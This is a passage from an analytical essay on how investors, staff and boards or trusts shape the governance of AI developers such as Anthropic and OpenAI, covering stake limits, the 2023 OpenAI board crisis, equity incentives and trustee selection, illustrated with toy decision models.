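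That explains why the stake was not larger, but not how it passed 12%. Amazon's other shares were already 12.4% of those outstanding, so no notes should have converted if the limit were measured against outstanding shares. The contract probably uses a larger total that includes shares Anthropic has promised to staff and others but not yet issued. Amazon's 1.94 billion shares are 14.6% of the 13.2 billion outstanding and would be 12% of about 16.1 billion. Cape Fear Advisors put the total at 18.1 billion when counting every share that Anthropic's plans and contracts could create.

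Google has a similar limit of 14.99% and held 13.4%. If its $10 billion purchase had taken it past the limit, it would have bought fewer shares and lent the rest of the money, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). These limits are weaker protection than they look, because the investor can lift them. The prospectus records that Amazon "elected not to waive" its own at the listing, which shows that the choice was Amazon's. Non-voting stock also reduces disclosure. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) points out that companies define their main holders and related parties by voting shares, so Amazon and Google fall outside the parts of the prospectus meant to reveal such ties.

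Amazon obtained other rights with its first $4 billion, which it invested in 2023 and 2024. The UK's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), listed them in *Amazon.com Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC*. Anthropic had to consult Amazon on significant business issues and tell Amazon first about any possible change of control, so that Amazon could make a counteroffer. The right to be told first doesn't block a sale, but it may deter bidders who expect Amazon to outbid them. The CMA considered whether these arrangements gave Amazon "material influence", the lowest level of control that UK merger law recognises. It didn't decide, because Anthropic's UK business was too small for the merger rules to apply.

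Amazon and Google also sell Anthropic computing power. Anthropic has committed to pay Google at least $121.3 billion by 2033 and Amazon $110 billion by 2036, whether or not it uses the computing power. From January to September 2026, Anthropic earned about 44% of its revenue from customers who bought through cloud providers' marketplaces, according to *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). In its prospectus, Anthropic acknowledges that these companies are investors, customers, distributors and competitors all at once, and warns that they may put their own computing needs first.

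A contractual right is not evidence that anyone has applied pressure, as Zinner notes about Anthropic's suppliers. No public document shows Google, Amazon or Broadcom using these terms to change a decision about safety. Evidence of pressure would be a plan that Anthropic dropped after a supplier objected, or a director's testimony that the board avoided a plan because it feared an objection. The contracts do show which suppliers could hurt the company, and how badly, if they disliked a board decision.

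### DeepMind and the sale of the whole company

A company that sells all its shares has no later funding rounds in which to bargain. Google bought DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, in 2014. DeepMind's founders later spent years negotiating for more independence, and they suggested, among other ideas, a legal structure like those nonprofit groups use. They thought no single company should control AI as powerful as they hoped to build. In May 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported that Google had ended the talks and that DeepMind had told its staff the month before.

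By then the founders had nothing to offer Google in exchange for control. DeepMind lost £477 million in 2019, and in the same year Google's parent company wrote off £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed it. In Aghion and Bolton's terms, DeepMind needed a lot of cash and could promise almost none of its own, so the financier kept control in good years and bad. Google would have been giving away a control right it had already paid for. The founders could still have threatened to leave, but that leverage would have come from their rare skills, not from legal power over the company.

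A founder who wants a structure like the one DeepMind sought needs to get it into the charter or the sale contract before the money arrives. Even then, the buyer, as sole stockholder, could amend the charter and replace the board. For the structure to last, whoever guards the mission would need either a share with its own class vote or a contract that a court would enforce.

DeepMind still did work that served its stated purpose after losing the talks. A few months later it released AlphaFold, its system for predicting the shapes of proteins, along with a free database of predictions. But it did so with its parent's consent, and had no legal means of forcing the release if its parent had refused.

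### Does capital serve the mission?

Founders who accept investors' terms usually have a serious reason. They argue that a developer that cannot afford to train leading models cannot study the dangers of those models, set an example that rivals feel bound to follow, or expect governments to listen. Even complete control over such a company would do little to protect its mission. Anthropic made part of this argument in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), which holds that some safety research is possible only on large models, which are expensive.

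The argument is right that influence matters, but it leaves out what a larger company does when its guardian loses. Suppose new money would make Fernhill three times as big but cut the chance that the trust prevails from 90% to 40%. Let 1 be the good Fernhill does at its present size when the trust prevails. If Fernhill does neither good nor harm when the trust loses, the expected good rises from 0.9 to 1.2, and the trust should take the money.

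If each loss does harm equal to half of the good, the expected result is 0.9 − 0.05, or 0.85, without the money and 3 × (0.4 − 0.3), or 0.3, with it. In this example, taking the money is a mistake once the harm exceeds about 18% of the good. People who believe a badly run AI company could do enormous harm therefore have a stronger reason than most to care about the terms. They can still favour raising money if they think less careful rivals would otherwise take the company's place, because staying small would then prevent no harm.

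There is much stronger evidence that AI developers need capital than that they must give up control to get it. Seven suppliers, including Google, Nvidia and Broadcom, invested $26 billion in Anthropic alongside its listing. They paid the public price for shares with no general voting rights. OpenAI received SoftBank's money while its nonprofit was still in control. But both companies were raising money when investors badly wanted to own part of an AI developer, and founders can't count on such demand.

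The listing did not end Anthropic's need for money. It has about $900 billion of commitments, nearly all for computing, and $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026, by Zinner's figures. The $117 billion it expected to keep covers that first year and leaves about $46 billion. After that, Anthropic has to pay from its revenue or go back to investors, who can ask for more than non-voting shares if it has had a bad year.

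## What founders, executives and staff can demand by threatening to leave

Employees have leverage over a company that cannot replace them, just as investors do over one that needs their money. Suppose the directors elected by Fernhill's trust dismiss the chief executive for planning to triple prices. If the engineers who design the hearing aids say they will leave too, the directors cannot use their majority to make them stay.

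### Power over what a company cannot replace

Rajan and Zingales (2001), in *The Influence of the Financial Revolution on the Nature of Firms*, ask who has power in a firm that owns nothing unique. An older theory ties power to ownership. Contracts leave many decisions open, and whoever owns the one machine the business needs can insist on their own choice, because a court will protect their right to the machine. Ownership can't give anyone the same power over another person's skill, because nobody can own that skill.

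One example is the advertising agency Saatchi and Saatchi. Its institutional investors disliked its direction and tried to discipline the chairman, Maurice Saatchi, by cutting his pay. He left, and many key executives and some important clients went with him. The shareholders still owned the agency, but they had lost a sizeable part of the business.

Saatchi's power came only partly from his own talent. His colleagues and clients had grown used to working with him and would have done less well without him, so they followed when he left. Rajan and Zingales think the directors should have acted much earlier. Most boards appoint and pay the top managers and let them decide the rest, including who reports to whom and who sees which clients. Those decisions determine whether people come to depend on the company or on one manager.

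*Power in a Theory of the Firm* (1998) argues that a firm can also create power by controlling access to a critical resource. An engineer who gets access to Fernhill's designs and spends years learning them becomes valuable to Fernhill, but much of that knowledge is useless elsewhere. This ties the engineer to the company unless a rival can offer the same designs.

### The guardian's choice

When staff threaten to leave, a guardian has to compare enforcing the mission and perhaps losing them with giving way and keeping them. Here are some invented values that Fernhill's trust might put on each result:

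| Directors' decision | Staff stay | Staff leave |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dismiss the chief executive and keep prices low | 100 | 10 |
| Keep the chief executive and accept higher prices | 60 | – |

If the staff leave with probability p, the dismissal is worth 100 − 90p on average. That is more than 60 only when p is below 44%. In general, if success is worth W, giving way G and a walkout L, and W is the largest of the three, the guardian should enforce the mission when

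p < (W − G)/(W − L).

Now suppose a rival that sells expensive hearing aids offers jobs to all the engineers. They would lose less by leaving, so the probability of a walkout, p, goes up. A walkout would also do more harm, because the engineers would keep working, but for a company that no trust controls. If the trust now values a walkout at −50, it should dismiss the chief executive only when p is below 27%.

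A trust that expects great harm from a company without its mission may reach the opposite conclusion. If giving way is worth only 5 and losing everyone is worth 10, the trust should go ahead even if the staff are certain to leave. It should also consider that giving way shows everyone the threat works, so the next chief executive can use it too.

### OpenAI's five days in November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. The board said in a statement that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" (OpenAI, 2023). Four of the six directors made the decision: Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, and three independent directors, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. The independent directors owned no equity in OpenAI. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief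 executive. Greg Brockman, another co-founder, lost his position as chairman and resigned from the company that evening.

On Saturday, Reuters' *OpenAI's $86 billion share sale in jeopardy after Altman firing* (2023) relayed a report that a planned sale of employees' shares was in doubt. Investors led by Thrive Capital had been about to buy the shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. The board also explored a merger with Anthropic. Sutskever later told lawyers that Anthropic had at first expressed "excitement" about the idea, according to Drew's *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition*.

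Talks about Altman's return failed on Sunday. The board replaced Murati, who wanted him back, with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming company Twitch. By Monday morning Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, had announced that Altman and Brockman would join it to run a new AI research team, and that colleagues would follow.

That Monday, OpenAI's staff published a letter telling the directors to resign. Tech Monitor counted 505 signatures from 700 employees. By the end of the day, 747 of 770 employees, or 97%, had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). The figure of 91%, which also circulates, fits a count of about 700 signatures taken earlier in the day. Sutskever signed the letter, although he had voted for the dismissal. InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter* reproduces the text, in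 which the signatories wrote that they "may choose to resign" and join Microsoft. Microsoft had assured them of jobs, and Salesforce was also trying to hire them, according to *Sharks are circling OpenAI on the hunt for AI talent* (Jones, 2023).

On Tuesday Shear, whom the board had appointed, threatened to resign unless the directors gave him evidence of wrongdoing by Altman, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, an account by DeepLearning.AI. Late that night OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. The new board consisted of Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, as chair; the economist Larry Summers; and D'Angelo. The share sale was going ahead again almost at once, according to Heeter and Clark in *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns*. It closed the following February.

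The staff got only part of what they asked for. Mobile World Live reported that they wanted two new independent directors, Taylor and the former congressman Will Hurd, and the resignation of the whole existing board. Hurd never joined, and D'Angelo stayed. Altman returned without a board seat and accepted an investigation into the events. So on Tuesday night the directors could still negotiate some terms of Altman's return, but they could no longer keep him out.

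### Why the threat worked

Microsoft's offer removed most of what normally ties researchers to their employer. OpenAI's staff needed the company's models and a lot of computing power. Microsoft had a licence to the technology and ran the computers, so the staff could have moved together and continued much of the same work.

Microsoft's offer also changed what the directors could achieve by holding out. According to the letter, they had told executives that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". That position is coherent for a board that believes a badly run AI developer is worse than none. But after the offer, a walkout would have moved the work to Microsoft, where the nonprofit had no authority.

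Nobody knows how many people would have left. Employees risked little by signing, and the letter said only that they "may choose to resign". Sutskever testified in 2026 that he had signed to keep the company from being destroyed (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*). Money probably mattered to many of the signatories, since Altman's return would rescue the share sale, but loyalty to him, pressure from colleagues or anger at a board that had explained almost nothing would also have led people to sign. McCauley testified that the directors heard Altman and Brockman were phoning employees and describing "an evil coup" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

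The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still has the legal right to appoint and remove every director of the company (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). A walkout could put the same pressure on the foundation.

### What the dismissal was about

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. According to the summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. It found that the directors removed Altman because trust between them and him had broken down, not because of concern about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It also found that the directors had acted within their powers, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". They had moved quickly, without warning important partners or giving Altman a chance to respond. They had not expected to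 destabilise the company, which in the Fernhill example amounts to setting p close to zero.

OpenAI did not publish the full report, which was commissioned by a committee of the board that had replaced most of the old one. But the former directors also describe a loss of trust. Toner testified to "a pattern of behavior" related to Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. In an interview reported by Fortune (2024), she accused him of withholding information for years and said, for example, that the board learned from Twitter that ChatGPT had been released. She has also accused him of giving the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Sutskever had written the board a memo alleging a "consistent pattern of lying". Altman told the court that he considers himself honest. The ChatGPT example is weaker than it sounds, because OpenAI regarded the launch as a minor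 research preview and had already released the underlying model to developers.

These accounts are compatible with WilmerHale's finding, because the directors did not claim that a particular product was dangerous. McCauley testified that they doubted they could trust what the chief executive told them, at a time when the stakes for AI safety were about to rise. A board that depends on one person for its information cannot tell whether a product is safe, so its formal authority is of little use. Dismissing the chief executive was a reasonable way to regain real authority, but the directors had not prepared the staff or Microsoft for it.

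### Control as the price of joining or staying

Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders and its largest early donor, tried to gain control of it in 2017. That summer the founders agreed that OpenAI needed a for-profit company to pay for computing power. Emails published by OpenAI (2024) show that, in return for taking part, Musk wanted 50% to 60% of the equity, the post of chief executive and the right to appoint four directors, while the other founders would appoint three between them. Altman testified that Musk had first asked for 90% of the equity, CTV News reported.

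Musk expected his control to be temporary. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly". On a board of 16, his four seats would give him 25% of the votes, which he called his minimum. PBS reported that at the 2026 trial of his lawsuit against OpenAI, he confirmed that he had sought a majority stake and four of seven seats, and said that growth would have diluted both.

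Musk's terms made that dilution optional. A new director could join only if all but one of the existing directors agreed, so on a board of seven any two could block an appointment. Musk's four appointees could therefore have kept their majority for as long as they liked. A clause ending his extra seats on a fixed date would have tested his promise, but Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports Altman's testimony that Musk would not sign a contract limiting his control to the early days.

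Sutskever and Brockman came close to accepting Musk's terms. On 20 September 2017 they wrote to him that the terms could give him "unilateral absolute control" over artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as people across most work. Musk had told them that their ability to leave was their greatest power. They disagreed, arguing that a company close to building AGI would matter far more than any individual in it. Nine minutes after their email, Musk replied that he would stop funding OpenAI until they made a firm commitment to stay.

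According to OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026), Musk next proposed that he get two more seats on the nonprofit's board and that the two men promise not to quit for some time and sign a non-solicit agreement, which would have barred them from recruiting colleagues if they left. They never agreed, and Musk left in February 2018. OpenAI chose which of these documents to publish while defending itself against his lawsuit, which it won in May 2026, but Musk's testimony supports its account of the main terms.

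The co-founders' argument about leaving has held up when individuals left. Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024 and Murati that September, and the company carried on. The argument failed in November 2023, when nearly the whole staff threatened to leave at once for the same employer.

Musk made a similar demand at Tesla, where he was already chief executive. In January 2024 he posted that he was uncomfortable making the company a leader in AI and robotics unless he had about 25% of the votes. Otherwise, he said, he would prefer to build such products elsewhere. He owned about 13% at the time, having sold Tesla shares to help pay for Twitter. The threat was credible because he had founded an AI company, xAI, the year before. He said he would have accepted dual-class stock but understood that Tesla could not introduce it after going public.

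In September 2025, Tesla's board proposed giving Elon Musk up to about 424 million shares in twelve instalments if the company met a series of targets, the last of which requires a market value of $8.5 trillion. The chair, Robyn Denholm, warned shareholders that Musk might leave if they rejected the plan. They approved it on 6 November 2025 with more than 75% of the votes cast. Together with his existing shares and a 2018 award that the Delaware Supreme Court reinstated that December, the full grant would give him more than 25% of Tesla's shares.

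Tesla's shareholders were deciding about their own money, and they may have been right that keeping Musk was worth the dilution. A mission guardian has a harder decision. Musk argued that he needed enough votes to stay in charge of powerful robots but not so many that nobody could overrule him. Even if a founder who says this is sincere, a guardian still has to ask who could refuse the founder once he or she has those votes.

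### How pay in shares turns staff against a limit on profit

Startups pay staff partly in shares because they cannot match the salaries of large companies and because shares discourage people from leaving. Equity usually vests over several years, so employees who quit lose the part they have not yet earned. Rajan and Zingales call this delayed vesting "additional glue". But equity ties employees to the company's value, which a mission that limits profit reduces.

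OpenAI's early structure capped investors' returns, at 100 times their money for the first investors, and also capped the profit units that staff received. Suppose an employee has units worth $100,000, capped at ten times that amount. If the company's value rises fivefold, the units are worth $500,000 and the cap has no effect. If it rises twentyfold, they are worth $1 million with the cap and $2 million without it. The employee has little reason to object when the founders write the cap, but would gain $1 million from its removal after a twentyfold rise. OpenAI replaced the capped units with ordinary shares in its 2025 recapitalization.

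People who care about the mission have this interest too. Joshua Achiam, who had led OpenAI's mission alignment team, acknowledged at the trial that his equity was worth more than $10 million (The American Bazaar, 2026). That does not show that money changed his views. But Sutskever and Brockman admitted in their 2017 email to Musk and Altman that they had let "the idea of financial return 2–3 years down the line" drive their decisions, and that this was why they had not pressed Musk about control.

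The effect on a guardian depends on how much the staff's shares are worth to them compared with what they lose when the mission suffers. If Fernhill's 200 employees owned 10% of the company and higher prices raised its value from $1 billion to $1.5 billion, they would gain an average of $250,000 each. The trust would gain nothing, and opposing the higher prices would mean asking the people it relies on to give up the equivalent of several years' pay.

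### OpenAI's exit agreements

An employer can also use equity to keep former staff quiet. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, and forbade them to mention that the promise existed. Anyone who refused to sign could lose equity that had already vested.

Under documents that Piper published, OpenAI could also exclude former staff from the equity sales it organised. Its equity did not trade on a market, so these sales were usually the only way to turn it into cash. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused to sign, said the equity he expected to lose made up about 85% of his family's wealth.

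Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the clause. Piper then published company documents that gave OpenAI the power to do so and carried his signature. Within days OpenAI told former employees that they could keep their equity and released most of them from the promise.

The clause could have done harm even if OpenAI never used it. A guardian that doubts what managers tell it needs other sources, and people who have just resigned over a disagreement are among the best. The agreements made it expensive for them to speak publicly and also discouraged private warnings, since few people would want to risk breaking a promise whose limits were unclear.

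### The pay contest of 2025 and 2026

Competition for AI researchers has since increased the sums involved. In June 2025 Altman said Meta was offering OpenAI's staff signing bonuses of $100 million, and press reports that summer described packages of up to $300 million over four years. OpenAI responded with special bonuses. In October 2025 its current and former staff sold $6.6 billion of shares at a valuation of $500 billion.

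By May 2026 the valuation was $852 billion, about ten times that of the 2023 share sale. A 0.01% stake would have been worth $8.6 million in 2023 and $85 million in 2026, though new shares will have diluted the stake of anyone who kept their shares.

Employees with large unvested holdings are less likely to leave, so a rising valuation helps protect a guardian from a walkout. But a rival can cancel that protection by paying employees for what they would lose, as Microsoft and Salesforce were prepared to do in 2023. Staff who can sell their shares also have less reason to stay. And as the valuation rises, staff lose more from any decision that lowers the share price.

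### When staff enforce the mission

Staff can also use their leverage to defend a mission, sometimes at companies where no guardian exists. The clearest success came at Google in 2018, when about 4,000 employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage for the American military, and about a dozen resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract and promised not to develop AI for weapons, but it withdrew that promise in February 2025. Management could reverse the policy because the staff had not won a control right over it.

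Protest by a few people has been less effective. *Can Generative AI be Egalitarian?* (Feldman, Foulds and Pan, 2025) recounts how a Google manager told the company's researchers to retract a paper on the risks of language models or take their names off it. Timnit Gebru, one of the paper's co-authors, asked for an explanation and said she would otherwise resign later. Google accepted her resignation immediately, which she described as a dismissal. About two months later it fired her co-author Margaret Mitchell, citing breaches of its code of conduct and security rules. The paper was still published, but Google had lost two of its best-known internal critics.

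Jan Leike, who with Sutskever led OpenAI's research on controlling very capable AI, resigned in May 2024 and publicly criticised the company's priorities. Later that month OpenAI announced a safety committee, with Altman as a member, that had 90 days to review the company's safeguards (Fortune, 2024). The timing suggests that the criticism had some effect, but the committee could only make recommendations to the full board. Kokotajlo's refusal to sign achieved more, because it helped expose a specific clause that OpenAI could not defend in public and could easily drop.

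Former staff can continue their opposition in court. In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees filed a brief in Musk's lawsuit opposing the company's plan to end the nonprofit's control. Fortune (2025) reported that one of them declared the company had used its charter, a published statement of principles, as a "facade" to manipulate its workforce and the public. The next month OpenAI decided to leave the nonprofit in control, but it had also been in talks with the attorneys general, so it is impossible to tell how much the brief influenced the decision.

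The signatories of the November 2023 letter would also put themselves on this list. They wrote that the directors lacked "care for our mission and employees", and some probably believed that saving the company would best serve the mission. A guardian cannot assume that committed staff will take its side, especially if it has not told them its reasons.

Each resignation in protest also weakens the staff's leverage, because the person who left is no longer there to object to the next decision. Rosie Campbell, who worked on OpenAI's preparations for AGI, testified that the company became less focused on research and more on products while she was there. OpenAI dissolved her team in 2024, and she left because she saw no other job there in which she could do the same work. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI had hired hundreds of people since ChatGPT's release, many of them from product, sales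 and marketing. Earlier recruits had joined a noncommercial laboratory, often from AI research or safety. A guardian that wanted to hold back ChatGPT would have had to persuade the newer staff, who had joined when OpenAI was already a business with a successful product.

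## Who fills the seats on the board or trust that protects the mission

A guardian's members change over time, and whoever influences the choice of new members can weaken the guardian without changing its legal powers. Suppose five trustees run Fernhill's trust. One leaves each year, and the other four pick a replacement after asking management about the candidates. If management objects to anyone likely to oppose it, and the trustees agree to avoid conflict, then after five years every trustee will be someone management accepted. The trust will still elect three of Fernhill's five directors, but it may no longer choose anyone who would stop the chief executive from tripling prices.

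Short terms can speed up the erosion of control rights. Trustees with one-year terms need their colleagues' support every year, so the others can remove one they find troublesome by letting the term run out. This also makes it easy to drop a trustee who doesn't do the work, so the effect of short terms on the mission depends largely on whether management has a say in renewals.

If one of the trust's three directors on a five-person board resigns, the trust loses its majority at once, and each side has two votes. The trust's two remaining directors can still block a merger, because a tied vote fails. But if one of the other two directors is the chief executive, and the charter lets the chief executive break ties, the trust's directors can't block anything the other two support.

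Trustees also learn about the company mostly from the people they are supposed to check. Managers choose what to show the directors, and the directors choose what to pass on to the trust. A trustee with another full-time job may never hear about something they would have objected to.

### Directors who joined after the chief executive

Most of the evidence that appointments change a board's behaviour comes from ordinary companies. In *Co-opted Boards* (2014), Coles, Daniel and Naveen studied the large, medium and small American listed companies in the S&P 1500 from 1996 to 2010. They call directors who joined the board after the chief executive took office "co-opted", since the chief executive probably had a say in choosing them. On average, 47% of a board was co-opted.

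They then measured how much poor share returns raised the chance that the chief executive would lose the job. Raising the co-opted proportion of the board by one standard deviation, from 47% to 79%, weakened that link by about two-thirds. When the whole board was co-opted, the link almost disappeared. Chief executives with more co-opted boards also received higher pay, and that pay was no more closely tied to results.

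About 69% of directors counted as independent under the usual definition, but a board's share of these directors had no significant effect on whether it dismissed a chief executive who did badly. Boards monitored more closely when more of their members were independent directors who had joined before the chief executive arrived. Such directors made up only about a third of the average board.

Cause and effect are hard to separate because successful chief executives last longer and so outstay the directors who hired them. When Coles and colleagues removed the part of co-option that length of service explains, the effect on dismissals remained, but the statistical evidence was weaker. They also used a 2002 change in stock-exchange rules that made some companies appoint new independent directors. Those boards became both more independent on paper and more co-opted, and the results were broadly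 the same. The dismissal data are rough because the study counts every chief executive who left before age 60 as dismissed.

Later research found other signs of leniency. Co-opted boards are less likely to adopt clawbacks, which are rules for taking back executives' pay, and *Not clawing the hand that feeds you* found that the gap was wider where a clawback was more likely to be used. *How Co-Opted Boards Lead to Anti-Takeover Provisions* (Miah and Hasan, 2025) linked such boards to stronger takeover defences and poor financial performance. But *The bright side of co‐opted boards* found that companies with co-opted boards innovate more, apparently because their managers worry less about losing their jobs if a risky project fails. The same security might help a chief executive who wants to spend heavily on safety.

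The finding about formal independence is the most useful one for a mission guardian. A company can truthfully call its trustees independent because they own no shares and don't work for it, even if they owe their seats to its managers. The two-thirds figure doesn't carry over to trustees, because it describes how boards react to bad returns, and a trustee has to judge whether the company is keeping to its mission. The co-option measure is also no help at a company whose founder has always been in charge. Every outside director at Anthropic joined after Dario Amodei became chief executive, so all of them count as co-opted, whoever elected them.

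### OpenAI's two boards

At OpenAI, the company and the nonprofit that oversees it have mostly the same directors. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, which appoints the company's directors, had eight directors when the recapitalization closed in October 2025, including the chief executive, Sam Altman. Seven of them also sat on the company's board. The eighth, Zico Kolter, chairs the Foundation's safety committee and attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer.

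OpenAI promised that within a year a second director would serve only on the Foundation's board. In July 2026, as the company moved towards a possible stock-market listing, it added two finance executives, David Vélez of the digital bank Nubank and Robin Vince of the bank BNY, to the Foundation's and the company's boards, Quartz (2026) reported. In September the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who researches AI alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), as a director of the Foundation and an observer at the company. This appears to keep the promise by adding a newcomer rather than moving anyone off the company's board.

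If nobody else joined or left, the Foundation then had eleven directors, nine of whom also sat on the company's board. Replacing a company director against opposition would take six votes. Kolter and Christiano could supply two, and the other four would have to come from that director's fellow members of the company's board.

Ellen Aprill, a scholar of tax law and nonprofits, thinks this arrangement protects the mission better than earlier proposals, under which the nonprofit would mainly have given out grants. But she told Stokel-Walker that with so many directors on both boards, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". She also pointed out that outsiders can't easily judge how well OpenAI governs itself, because the law requires it to publish so little.

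OpenAI says the boards overlap so that the mission and commercial success advance together, and "to avoid fragmented governance". The problem is real, because a separate Foundation board would know less about the company and might dismiss directors over a decision it had misunderstood. Shared directors learn about the company first-hand, which gives the Foundation more of what Aghion and Tirole call real authority.

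But an observer hears the same discussions as a director without sharing responsibility for the company's profits. OpenAI could make most of the Foundation's directors observers on the company's board and lose little information. The two boards would disagree more often, but the Foundation's board is not much use in protecting the mission if it cannot disagree with the company.

### Anthropic's trustees

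Anthropic kept its guardian separate from its board. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust has seats for five trustees, who own no shares in the company and receive pay only for their time. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the company's founding statement of 2023, explains that the company's board chose the first five after a year-long search. They were:

- Neil Buddy Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and chairs the trust
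- Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND
- Kanika Bahl, head of the development charity Evidence Action
- Zach Robinson, then interim head of the charity Effective Ventures US
- Paul Christiano, the same researcher who joined OpenAI's Foundation three years later

Anthropic's trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. The lawyers who designed the trust, writing for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, compared this to how a hospital's directors choose new members. They wanted the trustees to have some independence but also to work closely with the company. In later announcements, Anthropic added that the trustees choose new members ["in consultation with the company"].

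Anthropic used that wording in July 2026, and it leaves unclear whether the company can block a candidate or only comment on one.

Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the choice of trustees is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals." He thought the founders' role in choosing the first trustees could help preserve the mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence.

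By July 2026 Shah was the only founding trustee left. Bahl and Robinson finished their terms around January, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's supreme court, joined the trust. Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, was already a trustee. Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, joined in July. From late January to late October the trust had at most four of its five trustees, and for most of that time it had three. If the trustees decide by a majority of those serving, two people could have chosen most of Anthropic's board.

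Cuéllar left in August, after about seven months, to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. Reuters' *Anthropic names global affairs chief* reported that he would work under the company's president, Daniela Amodei. There is no evidence that the prospect of a job affected anything he did as a trustee. But a ban on owning shares does not remove the incentive of a well-paid job, and trustees who see a colleague hired may wonder whether they could be next. Requiring former trustees to wait two years before working for the company would remove most of this incentive.

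According to Kahn's *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (2026), Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist, took one of the two open seats in October. Until that month he had advised Harvard's largest faculty on AI, a role in which he helped it get access to models from Anthropic and others, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Former Harvard AI Adviser Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust Weeks After Stepping Down* (2026). Having been a customer is a much weaker tie to the company than having worked there, and it may have taught him something about the product.

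Outsiders could not check the rules behind any of these choices because the trust's terms were still secret days before the prospectus came out, according to Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal report. loops noted that the trust also appeared to be a party to an unpublished voting agreement that might commit it to electing certain directors.

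### The directors Anthropic's trust elected

The trust was slow to fill its seats on Anthropic's board, although the charter entitled it to a majority from November 2024. It first appointed Jay Kreps, head of the software company Confluent, as Zach Stein-Perlman noted in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. It then appointed Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix. In April 2026, the trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Anthropic announced that the trust's appointees were now a majority. This was 17 months after the date in the charter, but within the four years that Anthropic had promised in 2023.

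It was unclear which directors made up the trust's majority on the board. Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft, had joined the board in February. Anthropic's announcement did not mention the trust, but loops concluded by elimination that the trust had elected him. Ewan Kingston, a professor of business ethics, at first thought so too, but later judged it more likely that Anthropic was counting Daniela Amodei as one of the trust's directors.

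The majority lasted about five weeks. Kreps resigned on 22 May, presumably over a conflict of interest, which left the board split three to three, and his seat was still empty on 7 October. Under the charter in force before the listing, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break ties as long as he was a director and had no conflict of interest in the matter. While the seat was empty, the trust's directors could therefore lose on his tie-break a vote they could have won four to three with the seat filled.

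There is no sign that the board ever split this way. The trust could also have ended the problem at any time by electing a director, so it allowed this weakness rather than having it imposed by the company. Finding a good director can take months, but a trust can prepare by agreeing on a reserve candidate in advance.

### Commercial experience or safety expertise

All four of these directors had helped run large companies. When the trust chose Hastings, Shah cited his leadership experience. Anthropic praised Narasimhan for overseeing more than 35 new medicines in a heavily regulated industry. The OpenAI Foundation made a similar case for Vélez and Vince, who had led large institutions through technological change. Vince had also been chief risk officer at the investment bank Goldman Sachs.

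People like this can tell whether a chief executive is exaggerating when he says a safety measure would ruin the company. They are also more likely to know how to replace a chief executive, which OpenAI's board failed to do in 2023.

The argument for safety experts is that a director who can't follow a technical dispute about a model's dangers has to accept management's account of it, and the guardian exists to make decisions about those dangers. Anthropic expected its trust to stay out of ordinary commercial strategy and concentrate on extreme events, for example by making sure the company's leaders test new models carefully for catastrophic risks. When the OpenAI Foundation announced Christiano's appointment, it argued that its governance is stronger with people "prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions".

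Safety experts have conflicts of interest too, because the field is small. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021, then became a trustee at Anthropic, and now helps oversee OpenAI. Experts may also understand a model's risks well but not know how to get a reluctant company to act on them.

A company's board needs both commercial and safety expertise because it decides on budgets and contracts as well as safety. A trust like Anthropic's mainly chooses directors and judges their performance, so it can manage with less commercial experience. But it needs someone who can tell whether the directors are asking the right technical questions. Advisers can help, but they don't vote, and trustees have to understand enough to know what to ask them.

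Anthropic's filing lists AI safety first among the areas of expertise trustees are meant to have. Yet Kingston observed in 2026 that the trust seemed short of people who understood how humans might lose control of AI, though Bernanke had endorsed a book warning of that danger. By late October, the trustees' main fields were global health, national security, economics and physics. The trust had begun that month with two trustee seats and a board seat to fill, any of which could have gone to an AI safety specialist.

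## Special voting shares that expire: the record of dual-class companies

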